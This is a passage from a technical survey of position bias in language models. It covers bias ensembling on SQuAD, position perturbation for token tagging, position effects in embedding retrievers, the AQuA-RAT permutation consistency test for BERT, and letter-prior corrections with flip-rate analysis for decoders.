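| Random position indices | 80.73 | 34.63 | 50.49 |
| Bias Product | 87.06 | 18.73 | 42.24 |
| Learned-Mixin | 85.15 | 79.79 | 81.64 |

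Learned-Mixin recovered most of the loss, leaving BERT 3.4 points below its score after training on a random sample of the same size. On the full SQuAD training set, which was not artificially skewed, it lowered BERT's score only slightly, from 88.63% to 88.44%. Results on other data were more mixed. When BERT was trained on first-sentence answers from NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, Learned-Mixin raised its score from 27.99% to only 44.50%.

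Ko and colleagues found that a simpler method, shuffling the sentences of each biased training passage, did just as well on SQuAD. BERT reached 81.90%, and XLNet reached 86.18%, compared with 79.16% for Learned-Mixin. They rejected shuffling as a general solution because a model can't learn to reason across sentences from scrambled passages. This weakness would hardly show on SQuAD, since most of its questions can be answered from one sentence.

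Bias ensembling also has weaknesses. Clark and colleagues justify the product by assuming that the biased cue and the rest of the input are independent given the label. They built a three-label dataset that violates this assumption, with a marker showing when the cue was unreliable. On the unreliable examples, Bias Product gave the label suggested by the cue a probability of 22.5%, whereas an unbiased model would have given it 33%. The main model had learned to cancel the bias model's contribution and kept doing so after the bias model was removed. Learned-Mixin avoided this by setting g to zero on those examples, and gave the label 34.5%.

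The method also removes only the bias that someone has thought to model. In *Look to the Right*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) found that BERT uses the distance between the answer and the nearest word shared by the question and the text. They trained it only on examples where the shared word comes before the answer. On examples where the shared word came directly after the answer, its F1 was 71.62%, compared with 92.49% for a model trained on all examples. A prior over sentences contains no information about this cue, and shuffling whole sentences leaves it in place.

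Shinoda and colleagues therefore trained a bias model whose only input was which words were shared. Learned-Mixin with this model raised the score to 82.66%, but when the shared word came directly before the answer, as it often did in training, it lowered the score from 88.38% to 86.25%.

### Names and word classes at unfamiliar positions

In token classification, a model labels every word, for instance as part of a person's name or as a verb. Training sentences are mostly short, so high position indices rarely occur. In CoNLL03, a collection of news text with labelled names, 80% of the sentences have at most 25 words, and more than half of the person names appear among the first five words of a sentence.

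*Impact of Position Bias on Language Models in Token Classification* describes a test that repeats each sentence up to ten times in one input and scores each copy separately. Each word keeps its immediate neighbours but appears at a different position in each copy. BERT's loss of 2.3 points on CoNLL03, mentioned earlier, is the difference between its scores on a single sentence and on the tenth copy. Two BERT variants with relative position encodings lost about five points, and ELECTRA, an encoder with absolute positions, lost seven. On TweeBank, a set of tweets labelled with word classes, BERT fell from 78.63% to 74.4%. The copies also make the input longer and more repetitive, so position may not account for the whole decline.

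The study's first remedy, Random Position Perturbation, changes only the position indices. For each training sentence, it draws a new index for the first word and shifts the other words by the same amount, while the special start token stays at 0. For example, words at positions 1 to 5 might move to positions 7 to 11. Over many draws, each label occurs across nearly the whole range of BERT's 512 positions.

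Context Perturbation changes the text around the sentence instead. It divides a training batch into groups of sentences whose combined length fits into 512 tokens, and joins the sentences of each group in several random orders. A group of three becomes three long inputs, each with all three sentences. A name from the start of a sentence can then appear early, in the middle or late in the input, and the model also trains with unrelated neighbouring text.

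| F1 of BERT | CoNLL03, single sentence | CoNLL03, tenth copy | OntoNotes 5.0, tenth copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90.66 | 88.35 | 81.76 |
| Random Position Perturbation | 90.91 | 89.64 | 81.42 |
| Context Perturbation | 90.88 | 90.00 | 81.46 |

Both methods helped on CoNLL03, but neither helped on OntoNotes 5.0, a larger set of labelled names. On TweeBank, Context Perturbation raised the tenth-copy score from 74.4% to 78.12%. Its training inputs, like the test inputs, place several sentences side by side, so part of its gain may come from training on long inputs. Random Position Perturbation does not change the text, so its gain is better evidence about the effect of position.

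None of these methods makes the model ignore word order, which would reduce the text to a bag of words. Random Position Perturbation shifts all the words together, so it keeps their order and spacing and removes only the link between a label and an absolute index. In the terms of the previous section, it averages the loss over shifts of the text, whereas option shuffling averages over permutations. Context Perturbation reorders sentences but keeps the word order within each one. Bias ensembling leaves the input unchanged and removes the reward for guessing from the sentence number, but the model can still use its position vectors to work out which words belong together.

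A uniform shift would have little effect on a model with rotary encodings, because it changes only the distances to the start token. The study tested both remedies on BERT, which uses absolute position vectors.

### Position bias in current embedding models

The problem persists in embedding models, encoders that turn whole documents into vectors for search. The model also converts the query into a vector, and the search engine returns the documents with the most similar vectors. The usual score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 100 here and is higher the nearer the right document is to the top of the first ten results.

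*Attention Calibration for Position-Fair Dense Retrieval* (Michail, Schuhmacher and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest measurements. The multilingual encoder gte-multilingual-base scored 87.16 when the relevant information was in the first third of a passage, 78.01 when it was in the middle third and 72.23 when it was in the last. Another encoder, bge-m3, fell from 88.77 for the first third to 71.88 for the last.

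The effect is worse in longer documents. *PosIR* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten embedding models in ten languages and grouped the documents by length to separate the effects of length and position. Its sensitivity index is one minus the ratio of the lowest score at any position to the highest. On average, the index rose from 0.18 for documents of up to 512 tokens to 0.41 for those near 2,048. Most models favoured early text, but NV-Embed-v2 favoured the end. Zeng and colleagues found no clear relation between the bias and model size, the direction of attention or the way a model forms its document vector.

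In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) shuffled the sentences of their documents and found that earlier sentences still contributed more to the vector, with both absolute and rotary encodings. Writers' tendency to put the main point first therefore does not explain the preference. Lee and colleagues suspect truncation during training, which cuts off the ends of long texts and so gives models less training on late positions.

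Models that read the query and the passage together mostly avoid position bias. In *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025), the embedding model bge-m3 scored 84.47 on SQuAD questions with answers in the first 100 characters, but 74.61 on those with answers after the first 500. A related model that reads both texts at once scored 93.53 and 94.52. An embedding model has to compress the passage without access to the question, so it can't select the parts relevant to that question.

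The strongest evidence on the cause of position bias comes from an experiment similar to that of Ko and colleagues. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) trained eight models, including BERT and ModernBERT, on queries about only the beginning, only the middle or only the end of documents. Every model came to prefer the part its training queries had covered. When the relevant text was at the beginning, ModernBERT-large scored 77.8 after training on beginnings and 47.5 after training on ends. When it was at the end, the scores were 44.7 and 74.3, respectively. Training on an even mixture cut the sensitivity index by 56–87% compared with the worst of the skewed training sets.

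Yu and colleagues also trained BERT with all its position vectors set to zero. This removed the preference for the beginning or the end, and retrieval still worked, with scores between 39 and 47. Finding a document on the right topic probably depends more on which words it contains than on their order, so retrieval can work without position information, although losing it would ruin the labelling of names.

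Standard benchmarks can hide the bias, or even give more biased models higher scores, which could lead a developer to choose them. On FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark where most of the evidence is near the start of the document, the models trained on beginnings averaged 49.1, while those trained on the even mixture averaged 35.7.

Adjusting a model's attention can also reduce the bias without retraining. In gte-multilingual-base, the final vector of the start token represents the document. Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026), in *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, found that this token attends most to early text. Their correction divides the document into blocks of, say, 128 tokens and gives each block the same total attention.

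Michail and colleagues found that applying this in full to the upper half of the layers made the scores for the three thirds more even but lowered their average. The scores were 79.39, 79.56 and 74.18. When they left the start token's attention to itself unchanged and moved the rest only halfway towards equality, the scores were 85.91, 80.18 and 75.29. This average was higher than the original model's, but the last third still scored more than ten points below the first.

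## BERT on five-option maths questions

In 2021, Piekos and colleagues tested BERT on multiple-choice maths problems by moving the correct option to another position and leaving everything else unchanged. They counted how many of BERT's correct answers remained correct after the move, then tried three remedies, which they called "permutation invariant losses".

### The questions and their answer key

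The problems come from AQuA-RAT, a dataset of five-option questions with written solutions, called rationales. *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* introduced it in 2017. The researchers collected 34,202 problems of the kind found in exams such as the GMAT and GRE, and crowd workers wrote another 70,318 in a similar style. The researchers set aside 250 problems for development and 250 for testing, and removed near-copies of these from the training data. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for AQUA-RAT*, the version now in circulation has 97,467 training problems and 254 in each of the other two sets.

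Some of the problems make no sense without their options, so a model that can't read the options loses information it needs. One problem gives five functions and asks which of them satisfies p(a) − p(b) = p(a − b) for all a and b. The solution tries the functions in turn and stops at p(x) = x/2.

In 2017, ordinary neural sequence models scored between 20.2% and 20.8% on these problems, where guessing would give 20%. A model that wrote out its calculation as a small program reached 36.4%.

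The correct answers are not spread evenly over the slots, as the frequencies in Piekos and colleagues show.

| Share of correct answers | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 21.03% | 22.00% | 22.87% | 19.95% | 14.15% |
| Development set | 27.17% | 25.98% | 16.93% | 19.69% | 10.24% |
| Test set | 24.80% | 22.83% | 20.87% | 18.11% | 13.38% |

Always choosing A scores 24.8% on the test set. A model is unlikely to learn that rule, because C is the most common answer in the training data. Always choosing C scores only 20.9% on the test set.

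A model can learn from the answer key to avoid E, the last option. In the training set, C is correct for 22.87% of questions and E for 14.15%, which justifies a bias of ln(22.87/14.15) = 0.48 in log-odds against E relative to C. Learning the frequencies of all five options lowers log loss only slightly, from 1.609 for uniform guessing to 1.597. But a bias of this size can change the model's answer when it scores the options almost equally, as it does on most questions if its accuracy is little better than chance.

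### Training on shuffled solutions

Piekos and colleagues used BERT-base, the standard version with 12 layers. Its input was the question Q followed by the list of options P, and a linear layer f turned the final vector of the start token into five probabilities, one per slot:

p(slot | Q, P) = softmax( f( BERT(Q‖P) ) )

Here ‖ means that one thing follows the other. This is a slot-indexed head, which can't work without position information.

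BERT scored 28.3% when fine-tuned on the answers alone. Additional training before fine-tuning raised accuracy to 29.1% when it used only the questions, and to 32.3% when it also used the rationales. One task in this training was to fill in masked words and numbers, which for an equation such as 2 + [blank] = 4 amounts to solving it.

A further exercise trained BERT to tell whether two steps of a solution had been swapped, as they were in half the cases. The two steps could be anywhere in the solution in Reasoning Order Prediction (ROP), but had to be adjacent in a variant called NROP. BERT classified about 78% of cases correctly with ROP and 75% with NROP, so NROP was slightly harder, but it helped more with the maths questions. Accuracy on those was 35.4% after ROP and 37.0% after NROP, about level with the program-writing model of 2017.

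The rationales played no part in the final fine-tuning or in the test. BERT had to answer from the question and options alone.

### Five copies of every question

A score of 37% can include many lucky guesses. To separate these from questions the model could solve, Piekos and colleagues made the permutation consistency test. It presents each question five times, with the correct option in a different position each time, and gives a point only if the model answers all five versions correctly.

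The researchers' example is the question "How much is 27 / 3", with the correct answer, 9, in slot B. They made each new copy by swapping 9 with the option in the target slot.

| Slot of the correct answer | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **9** | 13 | 3 | 12 | 17 |
| B (original order) | 13 | **9** | 3 | 12 | 17 |
| C | 13 | 3 | **9** | 12 | 17 |
| D | 13 | 12 | 3 | **9** | 17 |
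| E | 13 | 17 | 3 | 12 | **9** |

A model that always chooses A now scores zero, because the correct answer is option A in only one of the five copies. A model that guesses at random on each copy independently has a 0.2⁵, or 0.032%, chance of getting all five right.

BERT scored 4.33% (11 of the 254 test questions), and BERT with NROP scored 11.02% (28 questions). BERT with NROP had solved 94 questions in the original order, so it got about 66 of those wrong when the correct option swapped places with a wrong one and nothing else changed.

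Guessing accounts for part of this fall. Suppose a model gets a share k of the questions right from their content and picks a slot at random on the rest. Its accuracy is then k + (1 − k)/5. An accuracy of 37.0% gives k = 21%, and the consistency score should be about the same, since random picks are almost never right five times. The actual score was 11%. For plain BERT, the same calculation gives 10%, and the actual score was 4.33%. Both scores are about half of k, so the order of the options changed the outcome even where the content gave BERT some help.

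Some of that loss may come from the unfamiliar order of the options rather than a preference for a slot. Many AQuA-RAT lists run in ascending order, such as 93, 94, 95, 96, 97 where the answer is 96. Swapping 96 into slot A gives 96, 94, 95, 93, 97. If BERT was trained mostly on sorted lists, the swapped copies would be unfamiliar for that reason alone, and the test can't separate this effect from a slot preference.

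The test also misses some order effects. A swap moves the correct option through all five slots, but each wrong option stays in place in four of the five copies. In the example, 12 is in slot D four times and in slot B once. A model that answers 12 when 12 is in slot A, and 9 otherwise, would pass the test, although it gets the question wrong in 24 of the 120 possible orders. The five cyclic orderings would reveal this error because they put every option in every slot once.

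Passing a reordering test also doesn't show that a model can do maths. Piekos and colleagues found that in the questions plain BERT solved, the right answer often stood out from the others, for instance as a round number or the only decimal. One question, about a ship and a plane, had the options 238, 289, 200, 287 and 187, and the answer was 200. A preference for round numbers depends on the content of the options, so reordering them doesn't remove it.

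The questions that BERT with NROP solved usually needed one or two operations. For example, one asks how many men can do in half a day what 8 men do in 6 days. The answer is 96, and the options are five consecutive numbers, none of which stands out. In a small study, 16 students of mathematics and informatics rated the difficulty of 18 questions, and their ratings followed the difficulty for BERT with NROP more closely than that for plain BERT. This suggests that training on rationales made the model use the content of the problem more, but most of the order effect remained.

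### AUG, SEP-NC and SEP-C

The simplest of the three remedies, AUG, is option shuffling with a fixed number of orders. Piekos and colleagues sampled 25 of the 120 orders and trained on those instead of the original one. With the notation used earlier for a question x with correct content a*, the loss is

L_AUG = −(1/25) Σₘ ln p(a* | x, σₘ), m = 1, …, 25.

This stops the model from benefiting from the uneven answer key. In 25 random orders, the correct option lands in each slot five times on average, and the differences even out over tens of thousands of questions if each question gets its own random orders. Piekos and colleagues do not state whether each did. They reasoned that leaving out the original order meant "there is no order bias", which is roughly true of the training data but not necessarily of the trained model's answers.

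SEP-NC encodes the question and one candidate answer C in separate runs of BERT. A small network f joins the two vectors and estimates the probability that C is correct:

o(C) = sigmoid( f( BERT(Q)‖BERT(C) ) )

The sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training is a yes-or-no task for each candidate, for which the usual loss is

L = −Σ_C [ y_C ln o(C) + (1 − y_C) ln(1 − o(C)) ],

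where y_C is 1 for the correct candidate and 0 for the others. At test time the model scores all five and picks the highest. No run of BERT ever receives the list, so this blocks every route from the order of the options to the answer. It also prevents the model from comparing options as it reads them, or from reading an option with the question in view.

The description of f leaves a puzzle. In the main text it has two layers, but in the appendix it is a single layer from 1,536 numbers to one. A single layer would be a serious limitation. Write q for the question's vector and c for the candidate's. The score before the sigmoid is then

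w_q · q + w_c · c + b,

and the first term is the same for all five candidates. It drops out when the model compares them, so the ranking depends on the candidates alone. Given the options 9 and 13, such a model would have to choose the same number for 27 / 3 as for 26 / 2. With two layers and a non-linear step between them, the question can affect the ranking. The two-layer version is the more plausible one, but a single layer isn't impossible, since plain BERT also earned points by choosing numbers that stood out.

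SEP-C gives the scorer the list back, in a form meant to hide its order:

o(C) = sigmoid( f( BERT(Q‖P_m)‖BERT(C) ) )

P_m is the list of options without letters and with modified positions. Position numbering restarts at each option, so the first tokens of all the options share one position vector, the second tokens share the next, and so on. In Piekos and colleagues' example, the list is 10; 20; 30; 40; 50 and each digit is a token. The digits 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 therefore share the first position, and all the 0s share the second.

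AUG is data augmentation and leaves the model unchanged. SEP-NC and SEP-C change the encoder's input and what the head computes, so if they reduce position bias, the reduction is mainly due to the architecture rather than the loss.

### What resetting the positions loses

Restarting the position count at each option removes information about the order of the options, but also about which tokens belong to the same option. For example, with one token per digit, the lists 10; 25 and 15; 20 both have 1 and 2 in the first position and 0 and 5 in the second.

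| List | Tokens at the first position | Tokens at the second position |
|---|---|---|
| 10; 25 | 1 and 2 | 0 and 5 |
| 15; 20 | 1 and 2 | 5 and 0 |

Both lists contain a 1 and a 2 in first position, a 0 and a 5 in second position, and a semicolon. BERT adds each token's embedding to its position vector, so the two inputs consist of the same rows in a different order. Reordering the rows given to attention only reorders its outputs, Attn(ΠX) = Π Attn(X), so each row gets the same result for both lists in every layer. The start token's final vector is therefore identical for the two lists whatever weights BERT has learned, so training can't make BERT distinguish them.

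The example with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 happens to avoid the problem because all five numbers end in the same digit. If five two-digit numbers have five different first digits and five different last digits, there are 5! = 120 ways to pair the first digits with the last, and BERT gets the same input for all of them.

Encoding C separately resolves some of the ambiguity. If the list has only two options and the candidate is 10, the leftover digits can only form 25. With three or more options, the ambiguity returns. Suppose the question is which number is closest to 17. Among 13, 10 and 25 the answer is 13, while among 13, 15 and 20 it is 15. SEP-C has to give 13 the same score in both cases because it cannot distinguish the two lists. It may still answer correctly by giving 15 a higher score, but SEP-NC could do that too, so the list does not add the comparison with the other options that it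 was meant to provide.

How often this affected BERT depends on how its tokeniser splits numbers. BERT's conventional method does not split every number into digits, as *How to Leverage Digit Embeddings to Represent Numbers?* (2024) explains. Subword methods keep frequent numbers whole and split others. The tokeniser of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, keeps 520 as one token but splits 521 into 5 and 21, according to *Learning Multi-Step Reasoning by Solving Arithmetic Tasks* (2023). If 10, 15, 20 and 25 are whole tokens, the two lists in the table are no longer the same.

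Whole numbers don't remove the problem, though, because many options have several parts. The options "5 hours" and "10 minutes" contain the same tokens at the same positions as "10 hours" and "5 minutes". The fractions 1/2 and 3/4 give the same input as 1/4 and 3/2, and AQuA-RAT has many questions with fractions as options. The digits matter more in some newer models than in others. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen models use one token per digit, while recent Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of up to three digits.

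Egressy and Stühmer (2025), in *Set-LLM*, describe the same failure with facts instead of numbers. In their example, two people have opposite opinions of Paris and London, and the inputs differ only in which city is "great" and which is "awful". With reset positions and full attention, a model can't tell the two people apart. Egressy and Stühmer fix this by also blocking attention between tokens of different options.

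SEP-C may also have a small leak in the other direction. In the published example, a semicolon follows every option except the last. If each semicolon counts as part of the option before it, the list 9; 13 has a semicolon at the second position, and 13; 9 has one at the third. When the options differ in length, BERT could then get some information about which one came last. Adding a semicolon after the last option would remove this leak.

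### What 254 questions can show

All three remedies raised the consistency score, with and without NROP.

| Consistency score | BERT | BERT with NROP |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 4.33% | 11.02% |
| AUG | 13.4% | 19.7% |
| SEP-NC | 15.0% | 22.7% |
| SEP-C | 16.1% | 23.9% |

The test set has only 254 questions, so these scores are weak grounds for ranking the methods. The standard error of a proportion θ measured on N questions is √(θ(1 − θ)/N), which is 2.7 points for a score of 23.9% on this test set. The gap between SEP-C and SEP-NC is smaller, at 1.2 points, or about three questions.

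Even a paired comparison, which looks at the same questions under both methods and is often more sensitive, wouldn't make this difference statistically significant. In the most favourable case, SEP-C solved three questions that SEP-NC missed and missed none that SEP-NC solved. If the two methods were equally good, a three-to-nothing split in one direction or the other would still occur a quarter of the time. So there is no evidence here that access to the other options helped.

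AUG isn't clearly worse than the other two either. With NROP, it trails SEP-C by 4.2 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 3.7, assuming the two scores are independent. This matters in practice because AUG needs no change to the model.

The gains over original training are better supported. AUG added 8.7 points to BERT with NROP, 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, and the SEP methods added more. The effect of NROP itself is also well supported. The simple formula for the standard error is unreliable for scores near zero, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval. The 95% Wilson intervals don't overlap, running from 2.4% to 7.6% for BERT's 4.33% and from 7.7% to 15.5% for the 11.02% with NROP.

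These errors cover only the choice of test questions, and training adds its own variation. Over different random starts, accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.0 points for BERT and 1.1 for BERT with NROP, but Piekos and colleagues give no such figure for the consistency scores. In a workshop version of the work, they also report that the accuracy of BERT with NROP was 28.23%, 34.11%, 29.80%, 36.07% and 32.55% as the amount of training text grew in five equal steps. More text should not make a model worse by four points, so swings of this size are probably noise.

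Choosing when to stop training was difficult for the same reason. Accuracy on the development set correlated at only 0.082 with accuracy on the test set. Adding 5,000 training questions to the development set raised the correlation to a still modest 0.401. The added questions are also less independent of the training data than the original ones, since crowd workers' variations of them may have stayed in that data.

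### A gap that should not exist

SEP-NC and SEP-C kept most of the original accuracy. Piekos and colleagues report 33.5% for SEP-NC and 35.4% for SEP-C, compared with 37.0% for BERT with NROP. They do not name the base model for the two new figures, but they call the results similar to the original methods' results, which suggests it was also BERT with NROP. With standard errors of about 3 points, neither figure is clearly below 37.0%.

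However, these accuracies are incompatible with the consistency scores. SEP-NC scores each candidate from the question and the candidate's own text. Reordering the candidates changes neither, so all five copies of a question get the same five scores and the same winner. The model must therefore solve all five copies or none. Since one of the copies is the original question, the consistency score must equal the accuracy. Yet the accuracy is 33.5% and the consistency score is 22.7%, a difference of about 27 questions.

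The small test set can't explain this, because both numbers should come from the same questions. Separate training runs could differ a little, but the 10.8-point gap is more than five times the largest standard deviation that Piekos and colleagues report for BERT's accuracy.

The 15.0% score of plain BERT with SEP-NC is also odd because it is about two standard errors below the 20% expected from a model that has no information about the order and can't solve the questions. Such a model would give the same arbitrary answer in all five copies, whereas the chance level of 0.032% assumes a fresh guess on each copy. SEP-NC should have done at least as well as arbitrary answers, so some information about the order probably reached the scorer.

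Position information may have reached the scorer through the option letters. On Hugging Face, the dataset stores each option with its letter, so the first option of one problem is the string "A)125". The appendix to the 2021 paper describes removing the letters from the list in SEP-C, but it doesn't mention removing them from the candidate C. If they stayed, the scorer received "B)9" in one copy and "D)9" in another, and could have learned from the answer key that E is rarely correct.

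Other explanations are possible. The program may have broken ties in favour of the earlier slot. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, may have been left on during the test, which would give identical inputs different scores. Or the accuracy and consistency figures may come from different models. Six of the eight consistency scores correspond to a whole number of questions out of 254, but 22.7% and 23.9% do not, which is slight evidence that the scores were not all produced in the same way. Those two could be averages over several runs, or errors.

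None of the conference paper, the workshop version and the project page by Piekos and colleagues explains the gap, and the paper's ACL Anthology entry lists no code that could be used to check it. SEP-C has a similar gap of 11.5 points, and the possible leak through the semicolons seems too small to account for it.

Piekos and colleagues do not report accuracy for AUG, so no comparison is possible. A consistency score of 19.7% alone does not distinguish wrong answers from unstable ones, because it could come from a model that solves 20% of the questions in any order or from one that solves 37% in the original order and loses almost half of them after a swap.

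### Later tests that require every copy to be right

Giving credit only for a full set of correct answers has since become common in tests of models that read both images and text. *MMBench* (2023) introduced CircularEval, which rotates the options of each question and requires a correct answer in every rotation. It stops testing a question at the first mistake, so weak models need far fewer runs than the number of options suggests. *MMCR* (2025), a benchmark of 276 questions about scientific papers, uses five options and five rotations, which makes it close in size and form to the 2021 test.

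Egressy and Stühmer use a stricter test, counting a question as solved only if the model answers correctly in every order tested. For questions with five options, they test 24 of the 120 possible orders. This can catch effects that swaps and rotations miss, but it needs many more runs.

Strict scoring lowers a model's result but may not change its rank. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) compared ordinary accuracy with a score that requires a correct answer under every rotation of the answer options, and found broadly the same order of models. A single run may therefore be enough for choosing between models, but it overestimates how many questions a model can reliably solve.

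Maths problems of this kind are no longer hard. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B scored 89.65% on MathQA, a related set of multiple-choice problems, with step-by-step reasoning and 53.74% without it. A model with few wrong answers can lose fewer points when the options move, but accuracy is a poor guide to how stable its answers are. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) measured accuracy and the flip rate over all cyclic orderings for several ways of prompting current models, and found that the two did not consistently change together. A two-stage method substantially lowered a GPT model's flip rate on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, with no clear change in accuracy.

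## Letter preferences in generative models and how to measure them

The BERT model in the maths experiment had an output layer with one row for each slot. A decoder such as GPT instead predicts the next token from its whole vocabulary, and it answers a multiple-choice question by producing a letter. Evaluators often end the prompt with "Answer:" and compare the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D.

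Each letter is a token, so a model can give it a high or low probability regardless of which option it labels. Ok and colleagues give an example in which Phi-3-mini, a small decoder from Microsoft, was asked "Which type of energy does a radiator give off?", with the options heat, light, solar and electrical. The model answered A in all four cyclic orderings, so it was right only when "heat" came first. In the other three orderings, "heat" still had probabilities of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32, but the option labeled A had 0.56, 0.56 and 0.68.

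A model that chooses option A too often could be favouring the letter A or the first slot. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng et al., 2023) reports that 20 models favoured particular option letters. It identifies a prior over the letter tokens as a main cause, alongside position effects that varied between models and tasks.

Changing the option labels separates a preference for certain letters from a preference for certain positions, and a newer test of this kind points more towards position. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) gave models only the answer options, without the questions, for 400 items from a Ukrainian examination for judges. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first option at similarly low rates with Latin letters (9.2%), Cyrillic letters (9.8%) and digits (9.0%). Its preference for the last option depended more on the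 labels, with rates of 41.5% for Latin letters, 47.7% for Cyrillic letters and 31.0% for digits.

### Why a causal mask favours early tokens

A decoder's causal mask is another possible source of position bias. The mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove that this mask favours the start of a text even without a position encoding. Their proof covers a simplified network with only attention layers and one head per layer.

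Suppose three tokens each spread their attention evenly over the tokens they can attend to. The first attends only to itself, the second gives half its weight to the first, and the third splits its weight equally among all three. In the next layer, the third token attends to vectors that already contain some of the first token. Multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers gives the total weight of each original token in the third token's vector.

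| Number of layers | Weight of first token | Weight of second token | Weight of third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 79% | 18% | 4% |

The general argument is similar. Trace any contribution back through the layers, and each step either stays at the same token or moves to an earlier one. A softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so every token always passes some weight to the first token. The first token attends only to itself, so weight that reaches it can't leave. With t layers, the weight of token j, for any j after the first, is at most

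C(1 − (j − 1)ε)ᵗ,

where C and ε are positive constants below 1. This bound shrinks to zero as layers are added, and it shrinks faster for later tokens. An encoder has no such trap, because every token can pass weight to every other.

The theorem gives a reason to expect a preference for early options, but it can't predict what a particular model will do. Real decoders have a limited number of layers, and they carry each token's own vector past the attention step, which slows the mixing. Wu and colleagues found that rotary encodings can reduce the weight of distant tokens within a layer, which partly offsets the effect of the mask.

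Experiments only partly agree with the theorem. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that most models, given lists of up to 160 candidates, chose mainly from the early part of the list. The preference remained when the numbering ran backwards, so low numbers were not the main cause. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the last option in Ovcharov's test.

The causal mask also prevents option tokens from attending to a passage that comes after them. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) found that models scored over 14 percentage points higher when the passage came before the options, and identified the mask as the main reason.

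### Estimating the letter prior and dividing it out

Researchers first tried to reduce order effects in decoders without retraining them. In 2023, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found that reordering the options could change performance by up to 75%, according to Megagon Labs' *Order Matters*. They improved accuracy by running a model on several orderings of the options and taking a majority vote, which multiplies the computation needed for each question.

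Zheng and colleagues proposed a cheaper correction, PriDe, which estimates the letter prior on a few questions and removes it from the rest. It works as follows:

1. Run a small sample of the questions, such as 5%, in all K cyclic orderings.
2. For each question in the sample, take the geometric mean of each letter's probability over the orderings, and rescale the results to sum to one.
3. Average these values over the sample. The result is the estimated letter prior.
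4. Run each remaining question once, in its original order. Divide each letter's probability by the prior and choose the letter with the largest result.

The method assumes that a letter's probability is proportional to the product of two numbers, one for the letter and one for the content beside it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Over a full cycle, each piece of content appears beside each letter once, so content adds the same average amount to every letter's log-probability, and any differences between these averages come from the letters.

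Suppose a model has a prior of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and its content preferences are 0.45 for "overpriced" and 0.55 for "expensive".

| Order | Probability of A | Probability of B | A divided by prior | B divided by prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| overpriced, expensive | 0.551 | 0.449 | 0.92 | 1.12 |
| expensive, overpriced | 0.647 | 0.353 | 1.08 | 0.88 |

The uncorrected model answers A both times. The geometric means of the two probability columns are 0.597 and 0.398, which rescale to 0.6 and 0.4, so the method recovers the prior exactly. After the probabilities are divided by this prior, the model chooses "expensive" in both orders.

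With four options and a 5% sample, PriDe needs 1.15 runs per question on average, compared with four for a full cycle. But it applies one average prior to every question. If the preference for A is strong on history questions and absent on science questions, the correction is too weak for history and too strong for science.

Another approach avoids the letter prior by removing the letters. *ABCD* (2026) proposes giving every option the same label and asking the model to answer with the full text of its choice. A separate model then matches the answer to the most similar option. This reduced variation across option orders, with little loss of accuracy. Neither method carries over directly to encoders such as Laya, which, as Khan and L point out, score each option instead of generating a letter.

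### Flip rate times positional skew

Researchers often judge a correction like PriDe by how evenly a model's answers are spread across the option letters. Ok and colleagues showed that this measure combines the flip rate with a second property they call positional skew.

Suppose a model answers every question in all K cyclic orderings. Let f(r) be the share of all its answers that are letter r. The pooled spread is the standard deviation of f(r) across the letters, and it is zero when the model uses all letters equally often.

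A question that doesn't flip can't make these shares uneven. The model always chooses the same content, and that content stands at each letter exactly once, so the answers to the question fall evenly on the K letters. Any unevenness must come from questions that flip. Let F be the flip rate and g(r) the share of answers to the flipping questions that fall on letter r. Then

f(r) = (1 − F) · 1/K + F · g(r).

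Subtracting 1/K from both sides gives

f(r) − 1/K = F · (g(r) − 1/K).

Each letter's deviation from an even share is therefore F times its deviation among the flipping questions, and the same holds for the standard deviations:

pooled spread = flip rate × positional skew.

The positional skew is the standard deviation of g(r), which measures how strongly the changing answers lean towards particular letters. Computing it doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

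For example, suppose 40% of four-option questions flip, and 40% of the answers to those questions are A, while B, C and D get 20% each. The deviations from 25% are 0.15 for A and −0.05 for each of the other letters. The skew is √((0.0225 + 3 × 0.0025)/4) = 0.0866, and the pooled spread is 0.4 × 0.0866 = 0.0346. Across all questions, A gets 31% of the answers and the other letters get 23% each, which gives the same spread.

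A very different model can have the same pooled spread.

| | Model with many flips | Model with few flips |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 40% | 10% |
| Flipping answers on A, B, C, D | 40%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 85%, 5%, 5%, 5% |
| Positional skew | 0.0866 | 0.3464 |
| Pooled spread | 0.0346 | 0.0346 |

The first model is unreliable on four times as many questions, but the pooled spread doesn't distinguish them. Ok and colleagues found a real case in which Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on PIQA, a set of two-option questions about everyday physics, had almost the same pooled spread as Llama-3.2-3B on the logic benchmark LogiQA, even though the two had opposite combinations of flip rate and skew.

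The identity holds for any set of orders that puts each answer option at each letter equally often. With the original order alone, a model that answers every question correctly would choose letters unevenly whenever the answer key is uneven. A model's answers can change with option order even when the pooled spread is zero, because opposite letter preferences on different questions can cancel.

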